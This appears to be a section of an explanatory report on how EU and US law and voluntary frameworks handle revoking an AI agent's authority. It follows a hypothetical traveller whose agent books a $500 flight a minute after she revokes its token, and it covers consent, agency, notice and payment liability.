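The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and the omnibus on AI does not amend it. Under Article 7(3), a person can withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving consent. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on consent give the example of a festival that collects consent through an online tick box but accepts withdrawals only through a call centre open on weekdays from 8 am to 5 pm. This breaks the rule even though the call is free. Likewise, a company that obtained the traveller's consent with one click could not require her to phone an office to withdraw it.

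This right protects the traveller directly, whereas Article 14 protects her only through whoever oversees the system. But it applies only if a company relies on her consent as its legal ground for using her data. Clicking "Allow" on an issuer's page may not count as such consent, because the agent's provider may rely on its contract with her instead. The right also covers the use of her data, not the token, so a provider that stopped reading her calendar but left the token valid might comply. Revoking the token would still be the safest way to make sure the reading had stopped. Withdrawing consent does not make earlier use unlawful, but she can then ask the provider to erase the data if it has no other legal ground for keeping them.

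Payment law comes much closer to requiring out-of-band revocation. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires a bank that issues a card to let customers report its loss or misuse at any time, free of charge, and to prevent all use of the card after the report. The block doesn't depend on the cooperation of the thief or agent using the card. This is a good reason to give an agent its own card, which the traveller can block without losing her own. No comparable duty covers her calendar or mailbox.

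### Voluntary guidance from NIST and Singapore

NIST's guidance does not by itself require private companies to offer revocation. Its digital identity guidelines state what a service "shall" do, but NIST writes them for US federal agencies, and private companies follow them voluntarily unless a contract or another rule makes them binding. Its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, also voluntary, recommends that organisations have mechanisms to deactivate AI systems whose behaviour does not match their intended use, and assign someone to operate those mechanisms. A concept paper on identity and authorization for AI agents, which NIST published for comment in February 2026, proposes a project and creates no duties.

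The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives more detailed advice. It recommends that an agent's authority generally last only for a set time or session, and that the agent not be able to transfer it. If followed strictly, the second recommendation would prevent the travel agent from delegating to the flight agent. The traveller would have to authorise each agent herself, which would make revocation easier to trace but require more of her attention.

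IMDA also recommends a central register of agents and their permissions, so that an organisation can remove identities it no longer needs. It wants organisations to be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline, halt an agent after a serious alert until a human has reviewed it, and deny actions by default when the human supervisors are unreachable. The framework does not set out how to revoke a token, but one of its case studies shows how authority can lapse. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. The credential covers only that run, so a human must authorise the agent again for the next one.

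Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with the framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A court could still consult such guidance when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

### When a revocation binds the airline

If the travel agent were a human assistant, US law on the 12:02 booking would be fairly clear. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) is a summary of that law which courts often follow, though it is not a statute. It distinguishes actual from apparent authority:

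- An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, because of what the principal has communicated to it, that she wants it to act.
- An agent has apparent authority if a third party reasonably believes that it may act for the principal, and this belief goes back to something she said or did.

The principal can normally revoke actual authority whenever she likes, even if she promised not to, though she may then owe damages. Her revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Apparent authority can last longer, ending only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. If the traveller dismissed her assistant at 12:01 and he booked a flight at 12:02 through a travel office that had dealt with him for years, the office could hold her to the booking. Similarly, under German law, if a principal tells a third party directly that someone may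 act for her, that authority continues towards the third party until she tells it otherwise, unless it knew or should have known that the authority had ended.

An AI system is not an agent in this legal sense. Under the Restatement's commentary, only a person can be an agent, and a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it. A program can still commit its user, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. Federal law also requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind. After a revocation, that attribution is in dispute. Because the traveller set up the AI agent and the airline saw a valid token, a court could resolve the dispute using the rules on apparent authority, but only by analogy.

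The company that provides the travel agent can be the traveller's legal agent if it has agreed to act for her. If she revokes out of band, her order goes to the issuer, and the company may not know about it. The company's actual authority would then continue after 12:01, even though its token no longer worked. The issuer should therefore also notify the company, through a channel separate from the AI agent.

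### Whether a revocation event counts as notice

Under the Restatement, a company has notice of a fact if it knows the fact, has reason to know it, has received an effective notification of it, or should know it to fulfil a duty to someone else. It probably doesn't matter that nobody at the airline reads the revocation events that arrive at its servers. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a company receives an electronic message once the message enters a system that the company uses for such messages, in a form that the system can process, even if no human is aware of it.

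If courts apply this to revocation events, the airline could have notice of a revocation before its gateway acts on it. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a receiver acknowledged and stored a revocation while four gateways went on accepting the agent's calls. An airline in that position would have received the message and would be responsible for the internal fault, so a booking its gateway accepted a minute later would probably not bind the traveller.

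A message that never arrived gives no notice by itself. But if the airline had promised to query the issuer before each payment and skipped the query to save time, the traveller could argue that it should have known of the revocation. An airline that learns only that her session has ended may reasonably assume that she logged out and that her agent may continue. To count as notice, the message should identify the grant and state that the agent's authority has ended. Issuers and services could avoid most of these disputes by agreeing in advance that a revocation binds the service as soon as its receiver acknowledges the message.

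### Payment losses before and after a report

Payment law puts most of the loss on the bank once the customer has reported a problem. The rules before the report differ.

| Rules | Customer's loss before the report | Customer's loss after the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU payments (PSD2) | Up to €50 if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card, but the whole loss if she was grossly negligent | Nothing, unless she acted fraudulently |
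| US credit cards (Regulation Z) | Up to $50 | Nothing |
| US debit cards and electronic transfers (Regulation E) | Up to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of it, up to $500 if she reports later, and possibly more if she ignores her statement for over 60 days | Nothing |

These limits apply only to unauthorised payments, which the two US rules define differently. For credit cards, a payment is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. If the airline could reasonably rely on the agent's token, the $50 limit may not protect the traveller.

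Even telling the bank may not end the traveller's liability. In Walker Bank & Trust v Jones (1983), the Utah Supreme Court held a woman liable for her husband's charges to her credit card account, although she had told the bank that she would no longer pay for them. He still had a card with his name on it, so merchants had reason to think he was authorised. Other courts have treated telling the bank as enough to end liability. An AI agent with a working card number is in a similar position to the husband, so the traveller should ask the bank to block the number, not just tell it that the agent may no longer use it.

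For debit cards, the definition of an unauthorised transfer does not mention apparent authority. But if a customer gave someone the means to use her account, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that they are no longer allowed. The official commentary applies this rule even when that person goes beyond what she allowed. Telling the issuer of the agent's token does not count as telling the bank.

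In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it. She can withdraw consent to a series of payments, and any later payment in the series then counts as unauthorised. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. But the customer and the bank agree on how she gives consent, and their agreement may not cover a click on the token issuer's page. The EU is preparing to replace these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which negotiators agreed on in November 2025.

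### The $500 booking

No settled rule covers an AI agent that pays after its principal has revoked its token. The table shows how existing rules might apply to the booking at 12:02 and, for each result, separates the settled law from the analogy needed to reach it.

| Situation at 12:02 | Likely result for the traveller | Settled law | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit card; neither the airline nor the bank knows | She owes $500 | The $50 limit does not cover payments made with apparent authority | Software with a valid token can have apparent authority |
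| US debit card; neither knows | She owes $500 | A helper with access to her account counts as authorised until she tells the bank otherwise | An AI agent counts as such a helper |
| EU card; neither knows | Unclear | Payments after she withdraws consent to a series are unauthorised | Revoking the token also withdraws her consent to the payments |
| US credit card; the airline has received the revocation | She owes at most $50 | The limit applies if there was no authority and she got no benefit | A revocation event counts as notice |
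| US debit card; she has told the bank | She owes nothing | Her report ends the helper's authority to make transfers | An AI agent counts as such a helper |
| EU card; she has told the bank | She owes nothing | The bank bears the loss from a misappropriated card after her report | An agent whose grant has ended has misappropriated the card |

From the table, it seems that the traveller should report separately to the token issuer and the bank. She should record the time of each report, since a difference of one minute may determine who pays.

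She should also not use the ticket. A principal who accepts the benefit of an unauthorised deal may ratify it, which binds her as if she had authorised it from the start. In the US, flying on the ticket would also defeat her claim that the payment was unauthorised, because she would have benefited from the payment.

Cancelling quickly may be easier than making any of these arguments. For flights to, from or within the United States, an airline must let customers who book directly at least seven days before departure either cancel within 24 hours without a penalty or hold the fare for 24 hours without paying. The traveller may therefore get the full $500 back without proving anything about the revocation, if she learns of the booking in time. The EU's 14-day right to cancel online purchases does not cover flights.

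### A proposal for delegation rights

None of these rules says what a service must do with an agent's unfinished work when the user revokes its authority. *Delegation Rights*, an economic analysis by Zhang and Xu, proposes such a rule as part of a wider right to let software use one's own accounts. A user could authorise an automated proxy to do what she may already do by hand. The proxy would act in her name and within the limits she set, and she could withdraw its authority at any time. Withdrawal would have three effects:

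1. The proxy's active credentials stop working.
2. Automated actions that are still pending stop.
3. The user's own account stays open.

Where data protection duties apply, the revocation would also trigger deletion or limits on how long others may keep the data.

The right depends on certification. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but it could refuse agents that had not proved, among other things, that they keep reliable logs and obey revocation. Zhang and Xu also suggest that the agent's provider should be liable if its software ignored a revocation, the platform if it was negligent in authentication, and the user if she knowingly authorised a malicious agent.

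This allocation does not settle the 12:02 booking, because each party may have followed the rules while the revocation was on its way. But Zhang and Xu's general principle is that whoever can best prevent or control the risk should be responsible. If the airline accepted the token because it reuses the issuer's replies for a minute to save queries, it chose that delay and should arguably bear the $500. The issuer should arguably bear it if the airline accepted the token because the issuer took a minute to send the event.

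A platform could object that the proposal makes it undo the actions of agents it never wanted. To stop an agent's pending actions, it has to distinguish the agent's orders from the user's, although both are placed in the user's name. Some orders will already have affected other people. A hotel may have turned away another guest to keep the traveller's room, and cancelling the booking shifts the cost of her revocation to the hotel. On a messaging service, the agent may have read her friends' messages, which revocation cannot undo. The platform would have to deal with these problems even though it could no longer keep such agents out.

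Certification addresses part of this problem. The required logs would help distinguish the agent's orders from the user's. A platform could still suspend a certified agent on documented grounds, such as abnormal load or unauthorised access to data. Zhang and Xu also accept that agents that handle other people's messages need stricter standards than those that compare prices.

The hotel's position is harder to settle, because the proposal does not say when it is too late to stop a pending action. Zhu and Wang's barrier offers a workable limit, since it stops only actions the platform has yet to decide on. The user could try to cancel the rest under the ordinary terms, and the hotel could keep a confirmed booking in force or charge its usual cancellation fee.

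A platform knows its own systems best, but Zhang and Xu warn that if it issues the certificates, it could use safety requirements to exclude competitors of its own assistant. A government agency would have less reason to exclude them but might update its standards too slowly. Independent auditors under public supervision look like the best choice where the platform sells a competing agent. The case for the scheme rests on a theoretical model and simulations with parameters that Zhang and Xu chose for illustration, so the scheme's costs and benefits on real platforms are unknown.
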